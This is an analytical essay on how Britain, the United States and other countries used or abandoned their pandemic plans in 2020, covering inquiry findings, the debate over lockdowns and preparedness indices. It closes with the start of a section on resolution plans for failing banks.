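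In October 2016, more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local emergency partnerships and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic with 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The scenario began in the pandemic's seventh week, so nobody could practise slowing the early spread of the virus. Public Health England, then the national public health agency, concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Hospitals planned to move patients into social care, which might not have been able to take them. Officials also relied on their memories of 2009 instead of looking at the plans, which fits Riecker's observation that people rarely refer to a plan during a response.

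Theresa May, then prime minister, discussed pandemic influenza with a committee of ministers in February 2017. The ministers agreed to consider whether asking non-essential workers to stay at home would slow a virus, to plan for pandemics of different kinds, and to look at "more radical measures" against transmission. Ministers faced these questions in 2020. Officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in March 2017 to follow up, but its work plan included none of the three.

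The board produced a draft emergency bill and some work on managing large numbers of deaths. It fell behind, first for lack of staff and then because officials had to prepare for a no-deal Brexit. It did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. The plans for extra capacity in hospitals and social care were still unfinished in January 2020, and the Scottish government had yet to complete 8 of the 22 recommendations from Cygnus. An official in Northern Ireland called the state of emergency planning there "dire".

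The strategy (Department of Health, 2011) had hardly changed. The department last updated the evidence reviews behind it, on antivirals, face masks, school closures and mass gatherings, in June 2014. Officials noted in November 2018, and again a year later, that the strategy needed a "refresh", but Hallett found that they had only minor changes in mind.

### Dropping the strategy in February and March 2020

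At first, British officials tried to use their influenza plans. In February the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which the 2011 strategy had assigned to advise ministers, recommended that the government keep using influenza assumptions and revise them as data came in. On 3 March the government published a coronavirus action plan with stages called contain, delay and mitigate. It warned that up to a fifth of employees might be absent in the worst weeks, the top of the range in the 2011 strategy. The Cheltenham horse-racing festival, with more than 200,000 visits over four days, went ahead from 10 March.

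On 12 March officials stopped testing people with mild symptoms and stopped tracing most contacts. They had too few tests, but the decision also followed the 2011 strategy, which moves from tracing to treatment once the virus is spreading freely. Up to this point the government's response can fairly be called an adaptation of the plan, though the stockpiled antivirals were no use against a coronavirus.

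The British government moved away from the plan over the next 11 days. On 16 March Prime Minister Boris Johnson advised everyone to avoid non-essential contact and travel. On 18 March ministers announced that schools would close to most children, and on 23 March Johnson ordered people to stay at home. The government was now trying to push infections down, an aim that the 2011 planners had not considered. Hallett distinguishes this approach, suppression, from mitigation, which slows an epidemic and lowers its peak even though a similar number of people will eventually catch the virus.

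Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the inquiry that lockdown was "an ad hoc public health intervention contrived in real time". There were no guidelines for when to start one or what it should achieve, so ministers had to choose a trigger while infections were multiplying.

Britain used parts of its earlier planning. The Coronavirus Act was based on the draft influenza bill and passed through Parliament in six days, from 19 to 25 March. The US Treasury had no such draft in the financial crisis of September 2008. The government issued the stay-at-home regulations under the 1984 Act, which the 2011 planners had said could be used to make regulations. The stockpile of protective equipment helped hospitals in the first weeks, but it had no gowns, which government advisers had recommended buying in 2019. Wormald said the country never ran out of protective equipment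 nationally, but admitted there were local shortages.

### The ministers' and officials' evidence

Matt Hancock, the health secretary from July 2018, told the inquiry that the strategy rested on a "flawed doctrine". He said it was "a strategy for dealing with the disastrous effect of a pandemic" when the country needed one to prevent that effect. He thought this a much bigger error than preparing for the wrong virus. His predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed that the doctrine was flawed and could not recall anyone advising him that the strategy needed updating. Hancock also confirmed that relying on voluntary compliance was a deliberate policy, which the government had reaffirmed in 2017.

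Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer from October 2019, only "half" agreed with Hancock. He accepted that planners had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but considered it sensible to have a practical plan for when everything else fails. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, said nobody could plan for every event, and the system depended on identifying the abilities the country would need and adapting them quickly. Planning for many kinds of pandemic would have taken more staff than she had.

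Wormald gave evidence about the belief that an influenza plan would serve for other diseases, which officials had summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". He explained that the influenza strategy ran alongside a separate programme for dangerous infections such as Ebola and MERS. That programme was for small numbers of patients, and its specialist centres for airborne infections had eight beds in all. The coronavirus was too widespread for that programme and too unlike influenza for the influenza strategy. Wormald later concluded that his department had been "overreliant on plans, period".

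The former chancellor George Osborne offered a different defence. He said the Treasury had not planned for keeping the population at home for months, and that as far as he knew no Western treasury had, because nobody had thought such a policy possible until China did it. This may well be true of a national lockdown, but it is harder to accept for smaller measures, since ministers had asked in 2017 for work on keeping non-essential workers at home.

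Hallett found that when the pandemic came, the government effectively abandoned the 2011 strategy rather than adapting it, and abandoned its doctrine too. She thought the strategy had never been properly tested. Britain's high ranking in international comparisons of preparedness had therefore meant little, because the country was prepared only to carry out that strategy. She held Hancock partly responsible because he abandoned the strategy when it was too late to improve preparations.

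Her finding is right about the central idea but too sweeping about what officials did. They used the influenza assumptions until about mid-March, and afterwards kept the draft law, the stockpile and SAGE. On this evidence, the plan went through three of the five fates in about two months, as officials adapted it, then set it aside, and used some of its parts as a menu. Whether they were right to set it aside is still in dispute.

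The plan's assumptions probably caused delays before anyone abandoned it. Because planners had expected the virus to spread whatever they did, nobody had built a testing system that could be expanded, and officials could not create one in a few weeks. According to Hallett, Britain had to build its capacity for testing and tracing "from scratch" during the pandemic. Dropping the plan removed the instruction to stop tracing, but Britain still lacked the laboratories it needed for testing.

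### The American playbook and the supply of masks

The National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy for the US president, finished a pandemic playbook in 2016, after an Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The 69-page *Playbook for Early Response to High-Consequence Emerging Infectious Disease Threats and Biological Incidents* consisted mostly of questions for officials, the decisions that followed from them, and the agencies responsible. Its list of possible threats included new coronaviruses, so it matched the events of 2020 more closely than the British strategy did.

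Politico, which published the playbook in March 2020, reported that Trump administration officials had been told about it in 2017. It had never gone through the full process to become the new administration's policy. In 2018 the NSC merged the office responsible for pandemics into another part of its staff.

An early question was whether healthcare workers treating patients had enough protective equipment. If they did, officials were to decide which signs would show that supplies were running out and find out whether more were available. If not, officials were to consider releasing equipment to the states from the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies. The most important item was the N95 respirator, a close-fitting mask that filters out at least 95 per cent of airborne particles.

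| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 January | A mask manufacturer in Texas offers to restart idle N95 production lines for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) |
| 31 January | HHS declares a public health emergency |
| 7 February | The State Department announces that it has helped send nearly 18 tons of donated supplies, including masks, to China |
| 24 February | The White House asks Congress for emergency money |
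| 4 March | HHS announces that it intends to buy 500 million N95 respirators over 18 months |
| 12 March | HHS places its first bulk order for N95s, worth $4.8 million |
| 18 March | Trump invokes the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private manufacturers |
| 21 March | HHS places a second order, worth $173 million |
| Early April | The stockpile has almost run out of protective equipment |

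Officials could have answered the playbook's question in January. The government had distributed about 85 million N95s from the stockpile during the 2009 pandemic and had not replaced most of them. At the start of March, HHS said it held about 12 million medical-grade N95s and 30 million surgical masks, roughly 1 per cent of the 3.5 billion masks the country might need in a severe pandemic.

The playbook prescribed releasing the stockpile in a shortage, but doing so sooner would not have helped much, because the states would have received only 1 per cent of what they needed. The playbook's questions about other sources of supply were more useful, as was its advice to seek emergency funding early and consider using the Defense Production Act. If officials had acted on these when HHS declared the emergency, they could have placed the first bulk order up to 41 days earlier.

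That is the most they could have saved. HHS had little money for such purchases until Congress passed an emergency law in early March, and hospitals worldwide were trying to buy the same masks while China kept much of its production at home. Some officials were also asking the right question without the playbook. Rick Bright, who ran the HHS agency that develops medical countermeasures, later said that he had pressed his superiors about masks from January. The playbook's question could do little if the people who saw the answer had no authority to spend money. It might have helped Bright if his superiors had been required to answer it.

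### The plans that replaced the playbook

An NSC official told Politico that the playbook was "quite dated" and that later biodefence policies had superseded it. HHS said it was working from newer documents, including a 2017 annex on biological incidents, a 2018 biodefence strategy and the 2018 Pandemic Crisis Action Plan (PanCAP). In May 2020 Kayleigh McEnany, the White House press secretary, made the same argument more forcefully, describing the playbook as a thin packet of paper and pointing to the 2018 plan and a large exercise in 2019.

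Newer plans did exist, and a government is entitled to replace its predecessor's documents, so the reply is better judged by how officials used the replacements. On 13 March, the day Trump declared a national emergency, the government completed a version of PanCAP adapted to the coronavirus. The New York Times obtained the roughly 100-page document, which was not for public release, and published it a few days later.

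The planners who adapted the U.S. influenza plan to the new virus correctly expected the pandemic to last 18 months or longer, perhaps in several waves, and foresaw shortages for the government, companies and consumers. Much of the rest of the plan assigned responsibilities to agencies, with HHS leading the federal response and FEMA coordinating support. Within a week Trump put FEMA in charge, setting aside the plan's main arrangement while thousands of requests for equipment were arriving from the states.

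American planners had thought harder than British planners about slowing a virus without drugs. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, had published guidance in 2007 and 2017 on closing schools, cancelling gatherings and keeping people apart at work. The guidance drew partly on research into American cities in 1918, where earlier closures seemed to go with lower peaks in deaths. On 16 March 2020 the White House advised Americans to avoid groups of more than ten and to work and study at home if they could. But the states had most of the legal power to impose restrictions, and CDC's guidance did not provide for the state-wide stay-at-home orders that began in California on 19 March.

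### Crimson Contagion

The exercise that McEnany cited was Crimson Contagion, which HHS ran in stages from January to August 2019 with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, and many local health departments and hospitals. In the scenario, tourists returning from China brought home a new influenza virus, and the first American case was a man in Chicago. The organisers projected 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospitalisations and 586,000 deaths.

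The draft report of October 2019 described several problems that returned within months. HHS was supposed to lead the response but did not have enough money or legal authority to do so. Agencies were unsure how HHS and FEMA would divide the work, and states did not know where to send requests for supplies. Participants were unsure how to use the Defense Production Act and found that American factories could not make enough protective equipment. Officials also gave inconsistent answers on whether schools should close.

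McEnany was right that the administration had run a serious exercise, but the exercise's results undercut her argument that the newer planning was ready. American officials had a better excuse than British ones for leaving the problems unsolved. They had less than three months between the draft report and the first news of the virus from Wuhan, while British officials had more than three years after Cygnus. Still, anyone who had read the draft report in January would have known to settle which agency was in charge, and the White House changed the lead agency in the middle of March.

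### Britain's plans since 2020

The British government revised its general arrangements before it replaced the influenza strategy. The 2022 National Security Risk Assessment included a wider range of pandemics. The government then published the Resilience Framework in December 2022 and the Biological Security Strategy in June 2023. The latter included plans for a system to monitor biological threats and a minister to oversee the work. Hallett welcomed parts of both but found few deadlines for judging progress. The framework's timetable ran to 2030, and the official in charge of the crisis centre told her there was no new money for it.

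Officials at the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) concluded that they should rely less on plans for particular diseases. Clara Swinson, its director general for global health, told the inquiry that it was moving to a system built around "core capabilities and resilience". DHSC has since organised its planning by how diseases spread, such as through the air, by touch or through insects. This should make it less likely that another virus falls between two programmes. It does not solve Woolhouse's problem, because a country can have laboratories and tracing teams and still have no agreed point at which to close schools.

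Hallett wanted the government to build its capabilities and prepare possible responses in advance. She recommended a strategy that would cover many scenarios, set out the likely health, social and economic effects of each response, and be thoroughly reassessed at least every three years. She also recommended a national pandemic exercise every three years, running from the first outbreak through several waves. In its January 2025 response, the government promised a national exercise that autumn. It published a Resilience Action Plan in July.

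The government called the exercise, Pegasus, the largest pandemic simulation in the country's history. Ministers and officials from all four nations responded to an imaginary new enterovirus, from the family that includes polio. The first three stages, held between September and November 2025, covered the disease's emergence, attempts to contain it, and mitigation. A further stage on recovery was to follow in 2026. Cygnus had used influenza and begun in the seventh week of the pandemic, and Pegasus corrected both faults. The follow-up to Pegasus will matter more than its design, because after Cygnus officials recorded the right lessons and then stopped meeting.

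The 2011 strategy was still unchanged when Hallett reported in July 2024, more than four years after ministers had stopped using it. The government web page for DHSC's *Responding to a UK flu pandemic* (2011) now has a notice that a new Pandemic Preparedness Strategy superseded it in March 2026. Britain took six years to replace the strategy, compared with the 38 days that Alaska gave the oil companies to replace their failed spill plan in 1989. Throughout those six years, the abandoned strategy was Britain's only published national strategy for a pandemic.

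## The dispute over setting the pandemic plans aside

British ministers and American governors set aside much of their pandemic planning in March 2020, and people still disagree about whether they should have. Some critics think the plans were sound and leaders dropped them out of fear. Others think the plans were written for the wrong disease and officials should have replaced them years earlier.

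### The case for the old plans

Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee defend the plans in *In Covid's Wake* (2025). They argue that experts had spent years studying non-pharmaceutical interventions (measures other than drugs and vaccines, such as school closures, quarantine and stay-at-home orders) and had found little good evidence that they worked, though nobody doubted that they would cause harm. The experts had also warned that politicians would be tempted to impose these measures to show that they were in charge.

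In a March 2025 interview that he and Lee gave to PBS NewsHour, Macedo said two events changed leaders' minds. A World Health Organization mission spent a week in China and recommended strict lockdowns to the whole world. Then modellers at Imperial College London projected 2.2 million American deaths by August 2020 without strict government measures, which Macedo thought led to "a kind of panic".

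Lee added that about a third of the American workforce had to keep working in person, so the virus would keep spreading whatever everyone else did. The government borrowed about as much, as a share of the economy, as it had spent on the New Deal and the 2009 financial rescue combined. Forty-three governors issued stay-at-home orders, and Democratic-run states kept theirs 2.5 times as long as Republican-run states. Yet when vaccination began, stricter and laxer states had similar cumulative death rates. Lee said this did not prove the measures useless, only that evidence for them was still lacking.

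The argument would still hold even if the measures turned out to have helped somewhat. People who write a plan in a quiet year can weigh lost schooling against lives with some care, while a governor who has just seen pictures of overwhelmed Italian hospitals probably can't. This is a good reason to have contingency plans. If it applies here, leaders needed strong new evidence before overruling the planners, and Macedo and Lee think the leaders had only a model and China's example.

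### What the 2019 reviews recommended

Macedo and Lee rely heavily on two reviews that appeared a few months before the pandemic. WHO's *Non-pharmaceutical public health measures for mitigating the risk and impact* (2019) covers 18 measures against influenza. Researchers at the University of Hong Kong reviewed the evidence and rated its quality "very low" for most of them. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, held a seminar on the book in May 2025. According to its account, Macedo said that WHO had advised against contact tracing, quarantine of exposed people, border screening and border closures in any circumstances. This matches WHO's summary table, but the detailed text includes a few exceptions, such as contact tracing in isolated communities at the very start of a pandemic.

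But WHO was willing to recommend measures that had only weak evidence behind them. Its grading system ranks randomised trials highest, then observational studies, then computer simulations. Randomly assigning cities to close their schools is difficult, so evidence on school closures will nearly always score badly. WHO's experts therefore weighed cost, feasibility and public acceptance as well. They recommended covering coughs although they had found no studies of whether it reduces influenza. For severe pandemics they suggested closing schools for a limited time, and for extraordinarily severe ones they would consider closing workplaces as a last step. They also wrote that the most effective strategy was to reduce contact between infected and uninfected people. They did not assess general stay-at-home orders.

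The other review, *Preparedness for High-Impact Respiratory Pathogen Pandemics* (Nuzzo, Mullen and colleagues, 2019), came from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in September 2019 and was written for the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an international watchdog. Macedo and Lee accurately describe what it says about non-pharmaceutical interventions. Nuzzo and colleagues found "a broad lack of evidence of efficacy" and little understanding of the side effects. They warned that leaders under pressure might use the measures in the wrong circumstances, and that governments had sometimes restricted travel to calm the public. They thought officials should tell political leaders how little evidence there was. They also noted that when Hong Kong tried to quarantine apartment buildings during the SARS outbreak, residents fled before the authorities arrived.

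The same review also supports the other side of the dispute. Nuzzo and colleagues complained that international reviews had concentrated on influenza, with little or no attention to other dangerous respiratory viruses. They called for studies of the measures in various settings, because effectiveness would depend on the virus, the timing and the place.

Both reviews contained advice for people writing contingency plans. They were not plans themselves, and they set aside no resources and named no one who would act. Whether leaders dropped a plan depends on what their own governments had written.

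### School closures in the American guidance

Several American plans and playbooks covered who would coordinate the federal response, but the relevant documents on closures and distancing came from the CDC. Its *Interim Pre-pandemic Planning Guidance* (2007), issued under George W. Bush, sorted pandemics into five categories by the share of sick people who die. For the two worst categories, in which at least 1 in 100 sick people die, it recommended that communities plan to send pupils and students home and close childcare for up to 12 weeks. They would also cancel large gatherings, spread people out at work and ask the households of sick people to stay home voluntarily.

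The trigger was a laboratory-confirmed cluster of cases in a state or region, with evidence of spread beyond one household. States would move through stages called Alert, Standby and Activate so they could act quickly when the virus arrived. Other departments planned on this basis. The U.S. Department of Education's *Pan Flu Guidance* (2007) discussed how schools would manage the prolonged closure that the CDC recommended for severe pandemics.

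Ten years later, Qualls, Levitt and colleagues (2017), in *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza*, updated the guidance for the CDC after reviewing about 191 journal articles. They gave three reasons for closing schools before many pupils fell ill, each with its own time limit:

- up to two weeks, to find out how dangerous the virus was
- up to six weeks, to slow local outbreaks while hospitals prepared
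- up to six months, to wait for a vaccine

| Measure | WHO, 2019 | CDC, 2007 | CDC, 2017 | United States, spring 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | Consider closing in severe pandemics | Close for up to 12 weeks in severe pandemics | Close for up to 6 months, depending on the aim | Almost all closed, most until the summer |
| Workplaces | Close only as a last step | Adapt, with more working from home | Adapt, with fewer meetings in person | Most states closed businesses they considered non-essential |
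| Households of sick people | Quarantine not recommended | Voluntary quarantine | Voluntary quarantine for up to 3 days in severe pandemics | 14 days at home for people exposed to the virus |
| Stay-at-home orders for everyone | Not assessed | Not included | Not included | Issued by 43 governors |

American guidance therefore did provide for school closures and distancing. Early estimates put the death rate from Covid-19 at 1 per cent or more, severe enough for the strongest measures in the 2007 guidance. The spring closures fell roughly within that guidance's limit of twelve weeks, which ran from the middle of March to early June. The six months allowed in the other version ended in mid-September, so districts that kept pupils at home through the following winter exceeded both limits.

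Macedo and Lee are right that the CDC had not planned for stay-at-home orders and general business closures. At the seminar, Macedo said that policies more like Sweden's would have fitted the Bush-era and WHO plans better. This is plausible for workplaces and the use of legal orders but wrong for schools, because Sweden kept schools open for children under 16. As the legal scholar Wendy Parmet notes in her review, *Reflections and Revisionism* (2026), their book does acknowledge that Bush's planners intended to use these measures. The charge of abandoning a plan better fits Britain, where the 2011 strategy expected most schools to stay open and relied on voluntary compliance.

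The CDC's *Interim Pre-pandemic Planning Guidance* described the case for combining several partly effective measures as a hypothesis that "remains unproven". It drew on simulations and preliminary studies of American cities in 1918. According to the CDC's *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (2017), a technical report that accompanied the update, St Louis and Denver had lower death rates in 1918 than Pittsburgh, which acted about a month after its first reported cases. These studies cannot rule out that other differences between the cities explain the gap.

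The 2007 planners also expected most communities to impose distancing measures at some point in a severe pandemic, with or without a plan. Without one, they thought the measures would come late and without coordination, doing similar economic and social harm with much less benefit. This bears on the charge of panic because, if they were right, the alternative to planned closures in March 2020 was badly timed closures, and few places would have stayed open for long.

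The trigger failed in any case, because most states could not have confirmed a cluster in time to act on it. In February 2020 the CDC's test kits were faulty, and until 29 February regulators required other laboratories to get approval before using their own tests.

### The argument that the plans were for the wrong disease

In Britain, Hallett's inquiry criticised the influenza strategy because it prepared the country to live with a pandemic's effects instead of preventing them, and because it had gone so long without being replaced. Her second report, in November 2025, cited modelling which suggested that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave.

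The American critics of *In Covid's Wake* also emphasise how the virus differed from influenza. In *Revisionism in the Wake of Covid*, Joshua Weitz, who studies how epidemics spread, discusses the book with the geneticist Greg Gibson. Each infected person passed the coronavirus to about three others in early 2020, compared with 1.5 to 1.8 in a typical influenza pandemic, according to the CDC's technical report. Many people spread it without knowing they had it, and people could catch it again within months. Gibson thought the Johns Hopkins review "was never going to sway the CDC, and nor should it have".

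Weitz argues that the measures worked by buying time. People who caught the virus after vaccination were far less likely to die than those who caught it before. Macedo and Lee's figures partly support him, since the least vaccinated state had 1.6 times the death rate of the most vaccinated one. But the value of buying time depended on a vaccine arriving soon, and officials could not know in March 2020 that it would. In 2019, Nuzzo and colleagues had called RNA and DNA vaccines highly promising, but no such product was licensed at the time.

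Weitz and Gibson give an example of a measure that the influenza planners had not considered. In autumn 2020 their university, Georgia Tech, regularly tested students and staff without symptoms so that infected people could isolate before passing the virus on. The programme found more than half of the university's reported cases, but other places found it hard to copy because laboratory supplies were short.

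The reasoning behind the old advice against quarantine also suggests that the advice may not have applied to Covid-19. Nuzzo and colleagues wrote that quarantine works better when symptoms take longer to appear, because officials have more time to find people who have been exposed. Covid-19 symptoms took about five days to appear, roughly twice as long as those of influenza. But they also expected quarantine to work poorly against a virus that spread easily through the air, as the Covid-19 virus did. Experts who applied their criteria in February 2020 could have disagreed in good faith.

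Preparing for a coronavirus would not have been enough either. The obvious model was SARS, which hospitals could stop by isolating the sick because patients were infectious mainly after they became visibly ill. British planners had pictured outbreaks of that kind, and a plan based on them would have missed people who spread Covid-19 while feeling well. Critics who say officials should have replaced the influenza plans sooner need to explain what planners could have put in a better plan without knowing the virus, and two Asian governments offered an answer.

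### Taiwan and South Korea after earlier outbreaks

SARS killed dozens of people in Taiwan in 2003, and the authorities sealed a Taipei hospital with more than a thousand staff and patients inside. Afterwards the government rewrote its law on infectious diseases and set up a permanent command centre that could direct several ministries in an epidemic. On 31 December 2019, the day China reported a cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan, Taiwanese officials began boarding flights from the city to check passengers. The command structure was running by 20 January. Writing in JAMA, Jason Wang, Chun Ng and Robert Brook (2020) counted 124 actions over the next five weeks, including border controls, home quarantine and rationing of masks.

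Taiwan used all four measures that Macedo listed as ones WHO had advised against, and it recorded seven deaths from Covid-19 in 2020. This counts against the view that the old advice was sound for every respiratory virus. Taiwan also never ordered its whole population to stay at home and extended the schools' winter holiday by only two weeks, which makes it harder to argue that lockdowns were unavoidable. Being an island helped, as did starting before the virus had spread. WHO had allowed that small island nations might consider closing their borders, but Taiwan, with 23 million people, was not a small one.

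South Korea's MERS outbreak of 2015 infected 186 people at a time when too few laboratories could test for the virus. In response, the government changed the law so that regulators could authorise a new test in an emergency before full approval. On 17 December 2019, about two dozen health officials and experts rehearsed a scenario in which a Korean family came back from China with pneumonia caused by an unknown coronavirus, as Reuters reported in March 2020. They worked out how to identify and test for the virus.

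South Korea confirmed its first case on 20 January 2020. A week later, officials asked more than 20 companies to develop tests, and on 4 February they authorised the first test. The country recorded about 900 deaths in 2020, in a population of 52 million. It postponed the start of the school year and restricted gatherings but had no national lockdown.

British officials had drawn a similar lesson about testing from Exercise Alice, but the Department of Health had not assigned the work to anyone. The main difference was that the South Korean government had turned its lessons into law and working laboratories. Apart from the lucky timing of their December exercise, the South Koreans did not foresee events any better than the British. Their plan depended on a general capability, so it did not require predicting which virus would come.

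South Korea and Taiwan both did less well later in the pandemic. *WHO's pandemic response recommendations after COVID-19* (von Agris, Bell and colleagues, 2025) reports that infections and deaths in South Korea peaked after about 18 months of successful containment, and that its total mortality ended up comparable to that of other high-income countries. That comparison depends on the measure, because South Korea's recorded Covid-19 deaths per head by early 2023 were roughly a fifth of the American figure. Most of Taiwan's deaths came in 2022, after a more contagious variant arrived. Vaccines were available by then, but many older people had not taken them.

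### Sweden

The Swedish government kept closer to its earlier approach of relying on voluntary advice. Upper secondary schools and universities moved to remote teaching in March 2020, but schools for younger children, restaurants and shops stayed open. The government limited public gatherings to 500 people and then to 50. By the end of 2020 Sweden's recorded death rate was around ten times Norway's, and many of the Swedes who died were old people in care.

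A government-appointed commission found in October 2021 that Sweden's pandemic preparedness had been inadequate and its early measures too slow. Its final report, in February 2022, called the choice to rely mainly on advice and voluntary action fundamentally correct, because Swedes had kept more of their freedom than people in many other countries. But it said the government should have taken stricter measures in February and March 2020, such as asking travellers from the Alps to quarantine and temporarily closing some indoor places. It also criticised ministers for relying too heavily on the Public Health Agency's advice.

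Sweden did better over the whole pandemic than its first year suggested. Von Agris and colleagues note that the Nordic countries had some of the lowest excess mortality (deaths above the normal number) in the world, despite some of the mildest restrictions. The commission's finding still matters because Sweden did have extra deaths in spring 2020, even if later years were better. Sweden's example shows that a rich country with high trust in its institutions could get through the pandemic without a general lockdown, but it gives less support to the view that Sweden was wise to keep its earlier approach in the first weeks.

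### Preparedness scores and deaths

Researchers have tried to avoid selective comparisons by comparing nearly all countries. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins center published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first, Britain second and New Zealand 35th, while Taiwan had no score.

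In *The Lancet* in 2022, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared infection rates and the share of infected people who died across 177 countries up to September 2021. Neither the index nor WHO's evaluations of preparedness had a meaningful association with either outcome. Higher trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections. If these associations were causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have cut infections by about 13 per cent, and doing the same for people's trust in one another would have cut them by about 40 per cent.

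By contrast, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) found in *BMJ Global Health* that countries with higher preparedness scores had fewer excess deaths relative to the number expected for their age structure, after adjusting for income. They were correcting for a bias in simple comparisons, which can make well-prepared countries look worse than they are. High-scoring countries tend to be rich, and rich countries record deaths more completely and have more old people, who were much more likely to die of Covid-19. Ledesma and colleagues therefore divided each country's estimated excess deaths by the number expected from the ages of its people and the death rates of a reference country. A country with 15,000 excess deaths where 10,000 were expected would have a ratio of 1.5.

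Correcting for age and missing deaths does not fully explain the disagreement, because the Lancet group had also adjusted fatality rates for age and used estimates instead of official counts. The groups also measured different outcomes. The Lancet group studied infections and fatality rates separately, while Ledesma's group studied deaths overall. Before testing the preparedness scores, the Lancet group adjusted for many national characteristics, including the quality of health care. If preparation saves lives partly through better hospitals, this hides some of its effect. Ledesma's group adjusted mainly for income, so some of the benefit it links to preparedness may come from things that wealthy and well-run countries do anyway.

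The positive result is also fragile. Both groups used estimates from the same institute at the University of Washington, and the association did not hold up when Ledesma's group switched to excess-death estimates from WHO and *The Economist*. Several of the researchers worked for the organisation that co-publishes the index, and Jennifer Nuzzo, who led the Johns Hopkins review in 2019, was among them. They reported the failed check themselves, so their ties to the index are more a reason for others to repeat the work than a reason to dismiss it.

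Neither study could measure whether a plan helped. The index relied on published information, from which researchers can tell whether a government has a plan and has rehearsed it, but not whether the plan's assumptions will fit the next virus or whether ministers will use it. Britain's score partly reflected planning that it set aside about five months later. Suppose that following a good plan cuts deaths by 20 per cent, but only a quarter of the countries with good plans follow them. The average benefit among those countries would be 5 per cent, which would be hard to detect when death rates differed severalfold between countries. One would therefore expect a weak association between scores and deaths whether plans were useless or useful but rarely followed.

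### Where the two sides disagree about facts

The contents of the American guidance are no longer in serious doubt, but researchers have not settled how many deaths the stay-at-home orders prevented. von Agris and colleagues cite an analysis by Herby and colleagues, which estimated that the average lockdown in Europe and North America reduced Covid-19 deaths by only about 3 per cent in the spring of 2020. Parmet cites a 2024 review which concluded that lockdowns had reduced the impact of Covid-19 but had notable unwanted effects. She also cites a study by Christopher Ruhm that linked American state restrictions to lower deaths.

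Macedo and Lee's comparison of states can't settle this either. Parmet objects that the virus crossed state lines and that the book does not seem to account for how closely people followed the rules. States hit early, such as New York, also had more reason to impose strict measures, which would make the measures look less effective than they were. Comparing crises in which officials followed their plans with crises in which they did not has the same weakness.

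Planners lacked certain evidence in 2019, and six more years of research have not supplied it. WHO (2026) suggests against stay-at-home orders in influenza epidemics and pandemics, on evidence of low certainty, but would consider them briefly in the most severe ones. It suggests considering early school and workplace closures in highly severe pandemics, on evidence of very low certainty. This is close to its 2019 advice, though slightly more open to closing workplaces. von Agris and colleagues complained that other WHO documents since 2020 had come to treat quarantine and mask-wearing as normal, often without a systematic review of the evidence. The 2026 guideline did follow such reviews, and its advice is more cautious than von Agris and colleagues had feared.

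### Where they disagree about values

Even if researchers knew exactly how many deaths each measure had prevented, people would still disagree about how to weigh lives against other losses. At the Penn seminar, Macedo quoted Francis Collins, who ran the US National Institutes of Health during the pandemic, as saying that public health officials attach infinite value to saving a life and none to preventing ruined livelihoods or lost schooling. Parmet thinks it unfair to blame epidemiologists for this, because weighing those costs was politicians' job. But someone had to do it, and an epidemiologist's forecast cannot determine how much lost schooling is acceptable to save a life.

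The two sides also disagree about who should bear the burden. In October 2020 several scientists published the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed that people at low risk live normally while governments protected the vulnerable. Macedo thinks officials should have given it a fair hearing. Parmet objects that the declaration asked for no sacrifice from those least at risk, and that more than 176 million Americans had a condition that put them at high risk. The first objection is about fairness, and the second is partly factual, since it concerns whether anyone could have protected so many people separately.

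Another disagreement is over what to do when the evidence is weak. Macedo and Lee would put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others, while Weitz and Gibson would put it on those who want to let a dangerous virus spread. Parmet says that before 2020 experts had mainly warned against quarantines and travel bans aimed at particular groups, which officials had a history of misusing. She thinks measures that apply to everyone raise different questions.

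Planners can ask people about these choices before an emergency. In late 2006, while the CDC was writing its guidance, a public engagement project found that about two-thirds of the citizens and interest groups taking part supported all the proposed measures. Participants said repeatedly that they would need secure jobs and incomes to comply. The CDC included this concern in its guidance, but it had no power over sick pay, and the longest school closures in the guidance were to last 12 weeks.

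## March 2023: resolution plans for failing banks

In its 2011 study of Lehman, the FDIC described how officials could have closed the firm with months of preparation. Regulators spent the next decade trying to make such preparation routine by requiring large banks to plan for their own failure. The first big test came in March 2023. According to BIS's *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026), four banks with combined assets of more than $1 trillion failed or needed rescuing that spring.

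### How living wills became compulsory

The Dodd-Frank Act required each of the largest American financial groups to write a resolution plan, or living will, explaining how it could be closed or restructured without a public rescue or a panic if it failed. A 2012 FDIC rule also required plans from individual banks with $50 billion or more in assets. Each bank had to explain how the FDIC could give depositors quick access to their insured money, sell the bank's assets for as much as possible and limit creditors' losses.

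The Financial Stability Board (FSB), a body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the main economies, set the international standard, which G20 leaders endorsed in November 2011. The standard calls for every country to have an authority that can take over a failing bank, replace its managers, move its business to a temporary "bridge bank" and write down its debts, all without shareholders' consent. Each global bank needs a plan and a crisis management group in which its home regulator meets the main foreign ones. In 2015 the FSB added a requirement for global banks to have enough shares and long-term bonds to absorb a very large loss.

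Switzerland rescued UBS in 2008 and rewrote its banking law in 2012. Its rules were among the most advanced in the world until about 2015, according to the Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024). After that, ministers made concessions to the big banks to keep them competitive.

### A weekend under the plan

Planners expect to do most of the work of resolving a failing bank between markets closing on Friday evening and reopening in Asia on Monday morning. The usual method for a global bank is single point of entry. The home regulator takes control of only the group's top company, so the subsidiaries keep making payments and serving customers.

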